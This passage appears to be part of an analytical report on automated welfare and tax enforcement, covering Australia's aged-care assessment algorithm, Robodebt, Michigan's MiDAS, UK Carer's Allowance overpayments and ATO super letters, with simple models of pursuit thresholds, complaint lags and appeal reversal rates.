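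Assessors cannot change this level. Talking points for calls to assessment organisations, released under freedom of information in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), state that for ongoing home support the result "must be accepted by the assessor". The override button remains only for short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and for residential care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers. An older person can ask for a reconsideration within 28 days. But Kate Chaney, an independent MP, wrote in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that a reviewer could only order another assessment, after which the system would again determine the result.

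The department's early guidance had promised assessors an override, according to Liao, a writer for an Australian aged-care website. Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override came before the 2024–25 budget, as reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data behind the tool, which came from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. It mainly examined whether the data could support a system that worked alongside funding assessments. The possibility that a human would still make the final decision was important to its opinion, and the review did not cover whether the system was good enough to replace that human. Yet when staff later asked about losing clinical judgement, the department began its answer with those same assessments.

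The department mainly argues for consistency: people with similar needs should get similar funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. That is a reasonable aim, since assessors using only their own judgment would sometimes disagree, but the algorithm can consider only what the form records. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reported that a 91-year-old man had died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had set for him, and that some assessors had resigned rather than approve results they thought harmful. Those assessors had no other way to object.

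Political pressure brought some changes during 2026. By late June the government had changed the correction process so that assessors would be able to reopen and amend an assessment. Sector experts called this a "workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The change helps if the assessor entered something wrongly, but not if the answers are right and the result is still unsuitable. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that by early July a bill to let humans override the tool had passed the Senate against the government's opposition, and that the minister had promised a separate oversight mechanism.

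On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law letting officials replace a clinically inappropriate result with their own decision. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the department merely noted this recommendation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. A parliamentary committee also recommended a clinical override in late November, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

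The Ombudsman did not test how accurate the tool's clinical results were, so it would be premature to call the tool another Robodebt. But it is good evidence that an agency can keep its staff and still remove their power to object.

### The harm that bottlenecks do

Aged care also shows why governments want to remove bottlenecks. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits and flaws in the tool among the reasons older people were declining faster. A careful human assessment is of little use to someone who becomes too frail to live at home while waiting for it.

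Scarce staff can also treat similar cases differently, as the Dutch official did in judging students by their cars. A shortage can also lead an agency to skip a check rather than act more cautiously, as HMRC, the UK tax authority, did in its child benefit review because it lacked experienced staff.

Errors can grow when staff don't get to them, as happened with Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2025–26, carers could earn up to £196 a week from a job, after tax and certain expenses, and still receive it. Anyone who earned a penny more lost the whole weekly payment of £83.30. HMRC sent alerts about possible breaches of the limit to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that the DWP examined only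 about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024.

Under such a rule, the longer the department takes to step in, the more a carer owes. At the 2025–26 rates, a carer who goes £5 over the limit every week will owe £333.20 after four weeks. After two years the debt will be £8,663.20, although the carer has earned only £520 above the limit. In 2023–24 the DWP identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000, and an early letter would have helped these carers.

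The number of people with outstanding Carer's Allowance debts rose from 80,169 in 2018–19 to 136,730 in 2023–24, and the total they owed rose from £150 million to £250 million. The unworked alerts do not explain the whole increase, because an overpayment enters the debt figures only once someone finds it, so better detection also raises the total. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that the department was finding overpayments earlier. There could have been further debts, still growing, among the cases whose alerts it did not investigate.

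Some of the department's own instructions were wrong, so more staff would not have fully solved the problem. Sayce blamed systemic faults rather than widespread mistakes by carers, and found that operational guidance issued in 2020 was inconsistent with the regulations. In an April 2026 ministerial statement, available in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026), the government accepted 38 of the review's 40 recommendations in full or in part and acknowledged that faulty guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings may have affected some cases. The department is reassessing overpayments from April 2015 to September 2025, and some carers may get refunds, according to DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*. If staff had worked through every alert on time, they would have stopped many real debts early, but they would also have applied the faulty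 guidance to more people.

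## Why does enforcement expand when another case costs almost nothing?

Agencies can't always work through every suspicious case, and the DWP left about half of its Carer's Allowance alerts alone. An agency that cares only about money should pursue a case when *p* × *S* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of recovery, *S* is the expected sum and *c* is the marginal cost, or the cost to the agency of pursuing one more case.

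### The pursuit threshold

Suppose an agency has a 20 per cent chance of recovering A$1,000 by pursuing a discrepancy, so the case is worth A$200 on average. If the staff time costs A$400, the agency loses an average of A$200 by pursuing it. If a computer can handle the case for A$5, the agency gains an average of A$195, even though the evidence against the person is no stronger.

The lowest chance of a debt worth acting on is *c* divided by *S*. It is 40 per cent when a case costs A$400 and 0.5 per cent when a case costs A$5. At the lower cost, the agency would make money by pursuing a group in which 99 people out of 100 owed nothing.

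The table applies the rule to an invented pool of 100,000 discrepancies, each worth A$1,000 if the debt is real. It assumes that everyone who owes the money pays and that nobody else does.

| Chance that the debt is real | Cases | People who owe nothing | Worth pursuing at A$400? | Worth pursuing at A$5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
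| 20% | 30,000 | 24,000 | No | Yes |
| 5% | 40,000 | 38,000 | No | Yes |

When each case costs A$400, the agency pursues 30,000 people, and 12,000 of them (40 per cent) are false positives who owe nothing. When each case costs A$5, it pursues all 100,000, and 74 per cent are false positives. The agency uses the same records and the same test at both costs, but at A$5 it goes further down the list.

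The agency still makes money on the weakest group, which brings in A$2 million for A$200,000 of processing. But its calculation leaves out the costs to the 38,000 people who owe nothing and still have to deal with a demand. If those costs average more than about A$47 each in time and expenses, together these people lose more than the agency gains.

It also counts every recovery as a success, although the chance of recovering money from someone differs from the chance that they owe it. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people paid Robodebt demands for money they did not owe because they could not show otherwise. Such payments raise *p*, so a method that frightens innocent people into paying can look more accurate than it is.

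When costs fall, an agency could still keep to the strongest 30,000 cases and either save the money or spend it on checking each case more carefully. But an agency judged by how much it recovers has little reason to do either.

### Robodebt's forecast and its cost

Robodebt's planners went well beyond the strongest cases. The Commission noted that officers had probably already found most of the money in those files.

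Yet the proposal forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from reviewing 866,857 discrepancies, according to the Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. That is about A$1,270 per discrepancy, including those where the person owed nothing. If half of them involved a real debt, those debts would have had to average more than A$2,500.

The savings never reached that level, partly because the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. Each additional case also cost much more than the planners had assumed, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to deal with enquiries.

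The government had expected its 2015 budget package, of which Robodebt was the largest part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Commission later estimated that Robodebt had cost A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back, or about A$565 million after subtracting estimated savings. The responsible minister read out this estimate in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The two figures imply estimated savings of about A$406 million. Money magazine lists A$112 million in compensation and A$30 million for the Royal Commission as separate costs.

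The A$1.7 billion forecast and the A$971 million result are not directly comparable, because the forecast also covered other measures and the result includes the expense of ending the scheme. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that the scheme lost money only because the people affected and their advocates fought it for years. Otherwise the government would have kept the A$746 million it later refunded, and Robodebt might have looked profitable, though a profit would not have shown that the debts were real.

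### Who pays when the agency stops paying

Some of the planned saving came from moving work to others, including recipients, who had to hunt for old payslips, and the former employers they asked for help. Many recipients lacked the means or ability to use an online system, and those who tried had trouble uploading documents and sometimes found the whole platform down. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum.

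Tribunals also took on some of the work. When a tribunal member set aside an averaged debt, the department might then have to obtain other evidence of the person's earnings. The department had moved part of its fact-finding to a later, more expensive stage that only people who appealed would reach.

Contesting a debt makes financial sense for a recipient only if the chance of winning times the sum at stake is greater than the cost of the dispute. Suppose someone gets a false demand for A$300 and has an even chance of finding the payslips to disprove it. Contesting is worth A$150 on average, so if it means losing two days' pay, they may be better off paying the demand. Murray and colleagues concluded that without payslips, many people had no practical way to contest a Robodebt.

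Automation lowered the department's threshold for making a demand, so small, doubtful debts became worth pursuing. People have the least reason to fight these debts, and automation also made the demands harder to answer.

### The pull of revenue

A government that has budgeted for a scheme's savings has to find the money elsewhere if it drops the scheme. The Australian government extended Robodebt to later years in two budget updates, and the Commission described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings. In the United Kingdom, HMRC projected a return of 14 to 1 on its child benefit checks.

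Michigan had a further incentive because a fraud finding carried a penalty of four times the overpayment. A $200 overpayment was worth $1,000 to the state if it could collect, so a case was worth pursuing with a fifth of the chance of success it would have needed without the penalty. Kohl reports that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the previous two decades. Some of those cases concerned claims from as early as 2007.

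Kohl also writes that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the system's launch. The agency's later review led to refunds of about $20.8 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The fund took in penalties and interest whether or not the findings behind them were sound, while the refunds covered only reversed cases in which the claimant had not appealed, and could include repaid benefits as well as penalties.

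Even if every refunded dollar had come out of the fund, the refunds would account for less than a third of its growth. The rest could have come from findings the agency upheld, wrong findings it never reversed, or other penalties, and the published totals don't separate these. The fund's growth therefore shows that the state had a strong financial interest in the system, but not how much of the money it took wrongly or whether officials kept MiDAS running for the revenue. Michigan's legislature has since cut the penalty to 100 per cent, so the state can now collect $2,000 on a $1,000 overpayment instead of $5,000.

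### Bus lanes and retirement savings

The same economics apply to traffic enforcement. A first bus-lane camera fine in New York City is $50, which hardly justifies posting an officer at the kerb, but a camera on a bus can record car after car along the route at little extra cost. In 2024 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the buses, acknowledged that its cameras had led to thousands of mistaken tickets, some for legally parked cars. A driver can contest such a ticket by pointing to the photograph and the street's parking rules, which is easier than reconstructing five years of fortnightly pay. But many people will pay the $50 if contesting it takes half a day.

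A current dispute in Australia concerns employers, who must pay a minimum share of each worker's earnings into a retirement fund, known as superannuation or "super". Those who pay late or too little owe the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) a charge. The ATO can send an employer a letter, which it calls a prompt, or carry out an audit or review. The ATO's *Super guarantee annual employer compliance results* (2026) gives figures for both in the 2025–26 financial year.

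| | Prompts | Audits and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 97,830 | 12,050 |
| Charges raised | A$467.3 million | A$700.4 million |
| Average per contact | About A$4,800 | About A$58,000 |

The ATO raised about 12 times as much from each audit or review as from each prompt. This fits the threshold rule, because a letter is cheap enough to send to employers who probably owe little or nothing. The ATO even sends prompts to employers who are only at risk of missing a deadline. A year earlier, it had sent 73,600 prompts and carried out 15,350 audits (Tse, 2025, *ATO recoups over $1bn in unpaid super for 2024-25*). Prompts then rose by about a third and audits fell by about a fifth, although the ATO warns that some figures are not directly comparable between years.

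In October 2026, senators questioned the ATO about the data behind these letters. Tse (2026), in *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*, reported that a restructuring expert had gathered more than 30 examples in which the ATO warned small businesses of a possible audit unless they paid or proved its data wrong. As with Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the agency's records.

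That can be hard if the letter doesn't explain the problem. Juliesa6 (2025), a tax professional posting on the ATO's community forum, had received a letter requiring super statements even though the business had paid early every quarter. Juliesa6 could not find out which employees or quarters the letter concerned, even after phoning the ATO. This is one side of one case, and the ATO may have had a reason for the letter, but it shows how an enquiry that takes little effort to send can create a lot of work for the person who has to answer it.

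The ATO had made data-matching errors before, warning taxpayers about undeclared rental income from properties that many of them did not own, according to Accountants Daily's *ATO ‘hypervigilant’ with oversight of AI activities, Hirschhorn assures practitioners*. The Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO Review Report* (2025) found that only 41 per cent of the ATO's letters have any measure of effectiveness. The ATO is under less pressure to find out whether a letter was worth sending when sending another costs almost nothing.

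On 17 November 2026, Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed that the ATO had paused the super letters while it improved its processes, according to *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026).

The ATO denies that it uses AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes. Santhebennur (2026) reported in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* that Jeremy Hirschhorn, one of the ATO's most senior officials, told the committee that the ATO has used forms of AI for decades but keeps them separate from its data-matching. This is a weak answer to the comparison with Robodebt, because Robodebt didn't need AI either.

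The ATO's results are a better defence. The ATO estimates that employers underpaid super by A$7.25 billion in 2023–24, or 6.1 per cent of what they should have paid. In 2025–26 it paid A$1.13 billion in recovered super into the funds of about 909,000 workers. Its prompts also differ from Robodebt in an important way, because they invite employers to correct a suspected shortfall and do not themselves impose a debt.

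Nobody has published the share of prompts that were wrong. Thirty complaints are too few to show that a programme sending almost 100,000 letters a year is unreliable, especially as the expert was looking for bad examples. But the A$467.3 million doesn't prove the letters were accurate either, because some employers may have accepted a charge they did not owe to avoid an audit. The ATO would have to check a random sample of its letters to find out.

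### When cheap enforcement helps

The recovered super averages about A$1,240 per worker. Few agencies would pay for a full audit to recover that much for one person, and few workers would sue for it. A high threshold therefore protects employers who have done nothing wrong as well as those who underpay each worker by a little. Employers who pay properly also lose out because they compete with businesses that don't. ANAO identified a similar problem with small-business tax debt, which can give businesses that don't pay an unfair advantage.

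Letters can't fully replace audits. Australia's national auditor had earlier criticised the ATO for moving from audits to "low-touch" nudges, and found that it was collecting less than 15 per cent of unpaid super a year, according to nestegg's *ATO fails to collect billions in unpaid super*. An agency that relies on cheap letters can miss employers who deliberately withhold super, since they can ignore a nudge, and still burden too many honest employers, some of whom may spend days answering one out of caution.

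Agencies can also use cheap processing to find people who are owed money. A Dutch birth registration triggers a child benefit application without the parents needing to know they qualify. An agency could use the same sort of record comparison to look for people it has underpaid, and at A$5 a case it could afford to correct even small underpayments. But under the pursuit rule it has no reason to do this, because each underpayment it finds costs it money. A legislature that wants automation to find underpayments as well as debts would have to require the agency to look for both.

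## Did the errors spread faster than complaints could reveal them?

Centrelink's old limit of 20,000 files a year allowed it to open about 385 a week. An agency that issues 20,000 demands a week will hear from unhappy recipients much sooner than one working at that pace, so automated mistakes could come to light faster. Whether this protects anyone depends on how many wrong decisions the agency makes before the complaints arrive.

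### A model of complaints

Suppose an agency makes *r* decisions a week and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A share *c* of the people affected complain, *L* weeks after the decision, and nobody in charge reacts until *C* complaints have arrived.

The agency then makes *r* × *p* wrong decisions a week. No complaints come in for the first *L* weeks. After that *r* × *p* × *c* arrive each week, so it takes another *C* / (*r* × *p* × *c*) weeks to reach the threshold. Multiplying the total time by the weekly number of wrong decisions gives the number made by the time of the alarm:

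*N* = *C*/*c* + *r* × *p* × *L*

Speed doesn't affect the first term. If one person in 20 complains, 500 complaints require 10,000 wrong decisions, however quickly the agency makes those decisions. The second term is the number of wrong decisions made in the last *L* weeks, which nobody has complained about yet. It grows in proportion to speed.

The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that 30 per cent of decisions are wrong, 5 per cent of those affected complain after eight weeks, and the agency reacts to the 500th complaint.

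| | 385 decisions a week | 20,000 decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions a week | About 116 | 6,000 |
| Complaints a week, once they begin | About 6 | 300 |
| Time until the alarm | About 95 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Wrong decisions by then | About 10,900 | 58,000 |
| Wrong decisions in the last eight weeks | About 900 | 48,000 |

With automation, the alarm comes more than a year and a half earlier, but after more than five times as many wrong decisions. The delay before people complain accounts for all of that increase. If people complained at once, both agencies would reach the threshold after 10,000 wrong decisions.

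The best remedy also depends on how fast the system makes decisions. At 20,000 decisions a week, reacting to the 250th complaint instead of the 500th would prevent 5,000 wrong decisions, while cutting the lag from eight weeks to four would prevent 24,000. At 385 a week, the earlier reaction would still prevent 5,000, but the shorter lag would prevent fewer than 500.

The formula covers only the wrong decisions made before the alarm, but an agency may keep running the system afterward. Each additional week adds 6,000 wrong decisions at the faster pace and about 116 at the slower one.

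Real complaints arrive less evenly than this, partly because press coverage prompts more of them. Glenn describes how Mr R checked his online government account on 2 January 2017 because he had seen the news. He found two letters whose deadline had already passed, and complained to the Ombudsman two days later.

### What delays or silences a complaint

Eight weeks is a plausible lag for Robodebt. Among Glenn's other case studies, Mr S went to the Ombudsman about eight weeks after learning of his debt, and Ms M about nine weeks after first hearing of a discrepancy. Ms D complained 14 weeks after her first letter, having tried to settle the matter with the department. The true average was probably longer, because Glenn's investigation reported in April 2017 and could not include people who complained after that.

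The department's timetable added to the delay because recipients had 21 days to answer before the system calculated a debt. At full speed, about 60,000 letters could go out before the first wrong debt appeared. People who had moved might not hear of the debt when it did. Ms B's letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years, and she was overseas at the time. Others first learned of their debts from a collection agency.

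In Michigan, an electrician named Brian Russell found out about his fraud charge when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund, Undark reported. He called the agency "probably hundreds of times". When he got through, it told him he had missed the 30-day window to appeal. State auditors found that about 90 per cent of the more than 260,000 calls to the agency's line in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Managers could have treated that volume of calls as a warning, although it does not show how many people the agency had wrongly accused, because many must have been repeat calls like Russell's and some would have concerned other matters.

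Robodebt's letters did not include the compliance helpline number until 20 January 2017, so people called Centrelink's general lines, where waits were long and staff often could not explain the debt. Errors were also hard to complain about when people could not see them. Ms D, for example, had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The department eventually cut her debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21, and she still did not understand why.

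Some people gave up and paid. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Schneider notes evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, and that some recipients felt pressured to borrow or draw on their retirement savings.

Other complaints were never counted. When a recipient disputed a debt and an officer recalculated it, the department often recorded this only as a reassessment. It also had no record of several calls that people described to the Ombudsman.

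The department told Glenn that complaints amounted to less than 1 per cent of the letters it had sent, but complaints can be that rare even when many letters are wrong. In the model, 30 per cent of decisions are wrong and 5 per cent of the people affected complain, so only 1.5 per cent of all decisions lead to a complaint. If 3 per cent of those people complained, the rate would be 0.9 per cent. An agency that acts only when complaints exceed a fixed percentage of its letters may therefore never act, however many letters it sends.

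A failure to respond could trigger income averaging in Robodebt and a fraud finding in MiDAS. People who had not seen the first letter were therefore especially likely to receive a wrong decision and especially unlikely to know about it. An agency that estimates *c* from the people it normally hears from will overestimate it.

### Robodebt's warning period

Public alarm about Robodebt came roughly when the model would predict, but the match means little because the model's inputs are invented. The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. In October the Ombudsman's office received so many complaints that it started tracking the scheme as an "issue of interest", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. On 6 December Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP, publicised complaints his office had received. Two weeks later the department learned that the Ombudsman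 intended to investigate.

Glenn counted 241 complaints about Robodebt debts between November and January, and the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017) gives a total of 331 by the end of March. The online system sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016. The periods don't match exactly, but that is about one complaint to the Ombudsman by January for every 525 people who received a notice.

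By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, though some of them owed a smaller sum. This first wave fits the model well because the department raised many of these debts before the press and the Ombudsman had time to react.

After that, lack of information was no longer the main problem. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the responsible minister explaining that averaging produced inaccurate debts. Late on 6 January the Sydney Morning Herald published an article by Peter Martin explaining why averaging exaggerated people's debts. The next morning Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull sent it to Alan Tudge, the human services minister. That evening Tudge forwarded it to his chief of staff, calling it "the clearest critique", and seven minutes later told Turnbull it was incorrect to say that the department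 simply averaged people's income.

Some officials tried to respond. Karen Harfield, the general manager in charge of the rollout, recalled suggesting around 4 January that the department consider declaring a major incident and re-examine the scheme's original assumptions. She said her superior angrily dismissed the idea. Barry Jackson, the department's acting head, asked what legal authority the department had for averaging, because colleagues had defended the practice as something they had always done. The department's chief lawyer and its most senior social security lawyer were both on holiday, so their stand-ins looked into the question. One of them thought the arguments for averaging were weak and drafted an urgent request for outside legal advice on 10 January. The Solicitor-General advised 32 months later that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

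Sources differ on how much the department slowed down in the meantime. The National Anti-Corruption Commission states that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements and resumed after the Ombudsman's report in April. But a Senate committee's 2017 report, *Design, scope, cost-benefit analysis, contracts awarded and implementation*, reported about 20,000 letters a week from November to March, with at least 200,000 people affected. Glenn also states that the department used redesigned letters from late January and February, so the pause was probably partial.

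According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, the government defended the scheme by using the media to attack people who complained and by maintaining that nothing about the system had changed.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

In his report, published on 10 April 2017, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services) when it made each decision, and that the system's rules reflected the law. The qualification removes most of the reassurance, because a program can average correctly and still produce a false debt.

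Glenn's own case studies showed this. Mr S's debt of A$3,777.43 and Ms H's debt of A$5,874.53 both fell to zero. Ms H's debt rested on the assumption that she had worked for one employer all year, although Centrelink had confirmed with that employer in December 2010 that she had left the month before. Glenn also found that the department had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, and he suggested testing a sizeable sample.

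Glenn rejected press reports of a 20 per cent error rate. That figure was the share of people who received a letter and were found to owe nothing once they had explained the discrepancy, and it had been similar under the manual process, at 17 to 26 per cent between 2007 and 2010. He was right that this was not an error rate, because it left out people who never replied and received a false debt. But the similarity should have worried him, because the manual process covered only the riskiest files. He noted himself that the full rollout might include more discrepancies that were not debts, so the share of people found to owe nothing should have gone up. One possible reason it did not is that averaging was creating debts for people an officer would once have cleared.

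The report did not address whether averaging was lawful. The Department of Social Services had given Glenn's office a short opinion, dated 24 January 2017, in which an in-house lawyer said averaging was lawful as a last resort. The lawyer had written it "on a general basis", without details of the data involved, and cited no statute or case. When investigators pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over its 2014 warning but falsely said the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior department official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

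The Department of Human Services also had influence over the text. After seeing an outline in January, one of its managers told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report".

The Ombudsman's office later complained that officials had withheld documents and made it harder to judge whether the scheme was lawful. The complaint is fair but only partly excuses the office. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that Glenn had taken none of the possible steps to resolve the legal question and could still have published the passage his office had drafted about it. The commission concluded that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good".

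The investigation brought some improvements. The department put the helpline number in its letters, sent the initial letters by registered post, and gave people 28 days from receipt to respond. It also stopped adding the 10 per cent penalty automatically when someone had been in contact. These changes made it easier to respond, which probably prevented some false debts.

But they mostly dealt with what people had complained about. When the department analysed its complaints in January 2017, they were mainly about confusing letters, uncertainty about what to do, and calls to the wrong unit. Complaints are better at exposing bad service, which everyone can see, than a bad formula that the debt notice does not mention. The department could therefore respond to the complaints and leave averaging in place.

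Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful when responding to journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. Meanwhile, tribunal members were setting aside individual debts. In 2018 the Ombudsman's office again raised doubts about averaging, but the department persuaded it not to mention legality in its follow-up report the next year.

### How much of the harm came after the warning

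The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, almost three years after the first national coverage. A Senate committee later estimated that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts. Of these, 99,404 had one from the online system by 27 January 2017, and up to 100,000 more could have received one from an interim version that began in July 2015, in which officers did the averaging by hand. That leaves roughly 234,000 people, more than half the total, whose debts came after January 2017.

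That leaves more than 230,000 people, over half the total, whose debts came after the warning reached the prime minister. The real number is probably higher, because the 100,000 are discrepancies that officers examined, not all of which led to a debt.

The first wave of errors spread because reviews were fast and complaints lagged behind them. The scheme continued after that because ministers and officials denied the fault and then relied on the Ombudsman's report. The speed of the reviews still made their denial far more harmful, since at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have opened fewer than 60,000 files between January 2017 and November 2019.

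## Could appeal results have given an early warning?

By February 2016, Michigan's appeal judges had upheld very few of the computer's fraud findings they reviewed. These results were the first public measure of the problem, because the agency did not disclose how many of its findings were wrong until ten months later. But they came out too late to stop the automatic fraud decisions, which the agency had already switched off in August 2015. Appeal results could have given an early warning only if managers had followed the judges' decisions month by month.

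### Michigan's appeals

Judges affirmed 8 per cent of the appealed fraud findings, dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency, according to the state Auditor General's review of MiDAS (Associated Press, 2017). They presumably reversed or modified the other 6 per cent.

FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* went too far in counting all 92 per cent as people presumed innocent, because a case sent back to the agency is still undecided. The dismissals are also ambiguous. A judge may dismiss a case because the agency has no evidence, but tribunals also dismiss appeals when the appellant doesn't turn up, which leaves the original decision standing. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their appeals, said that people took time off work to attend a hearing in person, only to see the case dismissed. This suggests that many dismissals favoured claimants,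 but it doesn't show how many.

Judges sided with the agency in 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud, compared with 8 per cent of those that did. The agency therefore lost most appeals of both kinds, but it did much worse when it alleged fraud.

The queue for hearings could have given an earlier sign, since an appeal joins the queue months before a judge decides it. The queue peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. But it included every kind of appeal, and the agency later counted only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that went through appeals. If each case produced one appeal, and all of them were waiting at the peak, they would have made up less than a fifth of the queue.

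Nobody appealed the other 62,784 fraud cases, so only about 7 per cent reached an appeal. One likely reason is that people did not understand the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a second audit found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal differ from people who don't, so the reversal rate among appeals depends on who appeals as well as on how often the agency is wrong.

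Suppose an agency gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A share *a* of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and so does a share *b* of the people with right ones. If the tribunal always reaches the correct answer, the reversal rate is:

*R* = (*e* × *a*) / (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

Very different agencies can produce the same *R*, as in this invented example.

| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
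|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 600 (30%) | 600 (1.5%) |
| Appeals against right decisions | 400 (0.4%) | 400 (0.7%) |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 60% |

Both agencies would report 1,000 appeals and 600 reversals, although one made 20 times as many mistakes. The careless agency looks no worse because a smaller share of the people it wronged appealed. Appeal results also made MiDAS look better than it was, since it sent many notices to online accounts that claimants had stopped using.

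Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of errors. Each agency in the example must have got at least 600 decisions wrong, or 0.6 per cent. To estimate the true figure, an agency would have to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody had appealed.

Michigan eventually checked all of its unappealed fraud cases and reversed 70 per cent of them. The appeal results were therefore an accurate sign that many other fraud findings were wrong. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because the 92 per cent of appealed cases that judges did not affirm includes some that they only sent back.

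### High reversal rates in normal times

British tribunals have for some time overturned most of the benefit decisions they hear, even in quarters when no one found a new systematic error. Claimants won 60 per cent of the social security appeals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026, the same share as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of new appeals had risen by 55 per cent, which the reversal rate does not show.

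Most of these appeals concern Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that claimants won 64 per cent of PIP hearings in the last quarter of 2025, but only 48 per cent of hearings about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

Yet according to the DWP, tribunals overturned only 3 per cent of the initial PIP decisions made between April 2020 and March 2025. Both percentages can be true because few decisions reach a hearing. A claimant must first ask the department to reconsider, and only a third of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. The department then conceded 21 per cent of appeals before the hearing. The 3 per cent is again a minimum, because it leaves out those concessions and the decisions the department corrected at reconsideration.

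A tribunal may also overturn a decision that was reasonable when the official made it. Michigan's judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of all the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, after automatic fraud findings had ended. The agency pointed out that people often present facts at a hearing that they had not given the agency.

Help with the appeal seems to matter too. In Northern Ireland, 58.2 per cent of oral hearings succeeded in 2025–26, compared with 72.3 per cent of PIP appeals where a representative was present, according to Law Centre NI's *Social security appeal statistics 2025-26* (2026). Some of that gap may be because advisers take on stronger cases or because PIP appeals do better anyway. But if advisers' help also makes appeals more likely to succeed, a charity that hired more advisers could push up the reversal rate even if officials made no more mistakes.

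For the same reasons, a low rate does not prove that decisions are good. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal changed 24 per cent of the Centrelink decisions it reviewed at the start of the 2026–27 financial year (*ART Caseload 2026-27*, 2026). This does not show that Centrelink is more accurate than the DWP, because the benefits, the claimants and the route to a hearing all differ.

### Which patterns say more

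Managers learn more from a sudden change in the share of appeals that succeed than from a high share. If similar people appeal each month with similar help, selection distorts each month's figure in about the same way, so a jump suggests that the decisions themselves have changed.

A control chart helps distinguish such a jump from chance variation. It plots each month's result against the usual average, with upper and lower limits that results would rarely cross by chance. For a percentage, the limits commonly lie three standard errors from the average. One standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of cases that month.

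Suppose Michigan's judges had decided 200 fraud appeals a month and normally affirmed 21 per cent of them, the same rate as in other cases. The limits would be about 12 and 30 per cent, so a month in which they affirmed only 8 per cent would have set off the alarm immediately. That volume is realistic, since the 4,955 cases over the 22 months of automatic fraud decisions average about 225 a month. With only 20 appeals a month, the lower limit would fall below zero, and even a month in which the agency lost every case would not set off the alarm.

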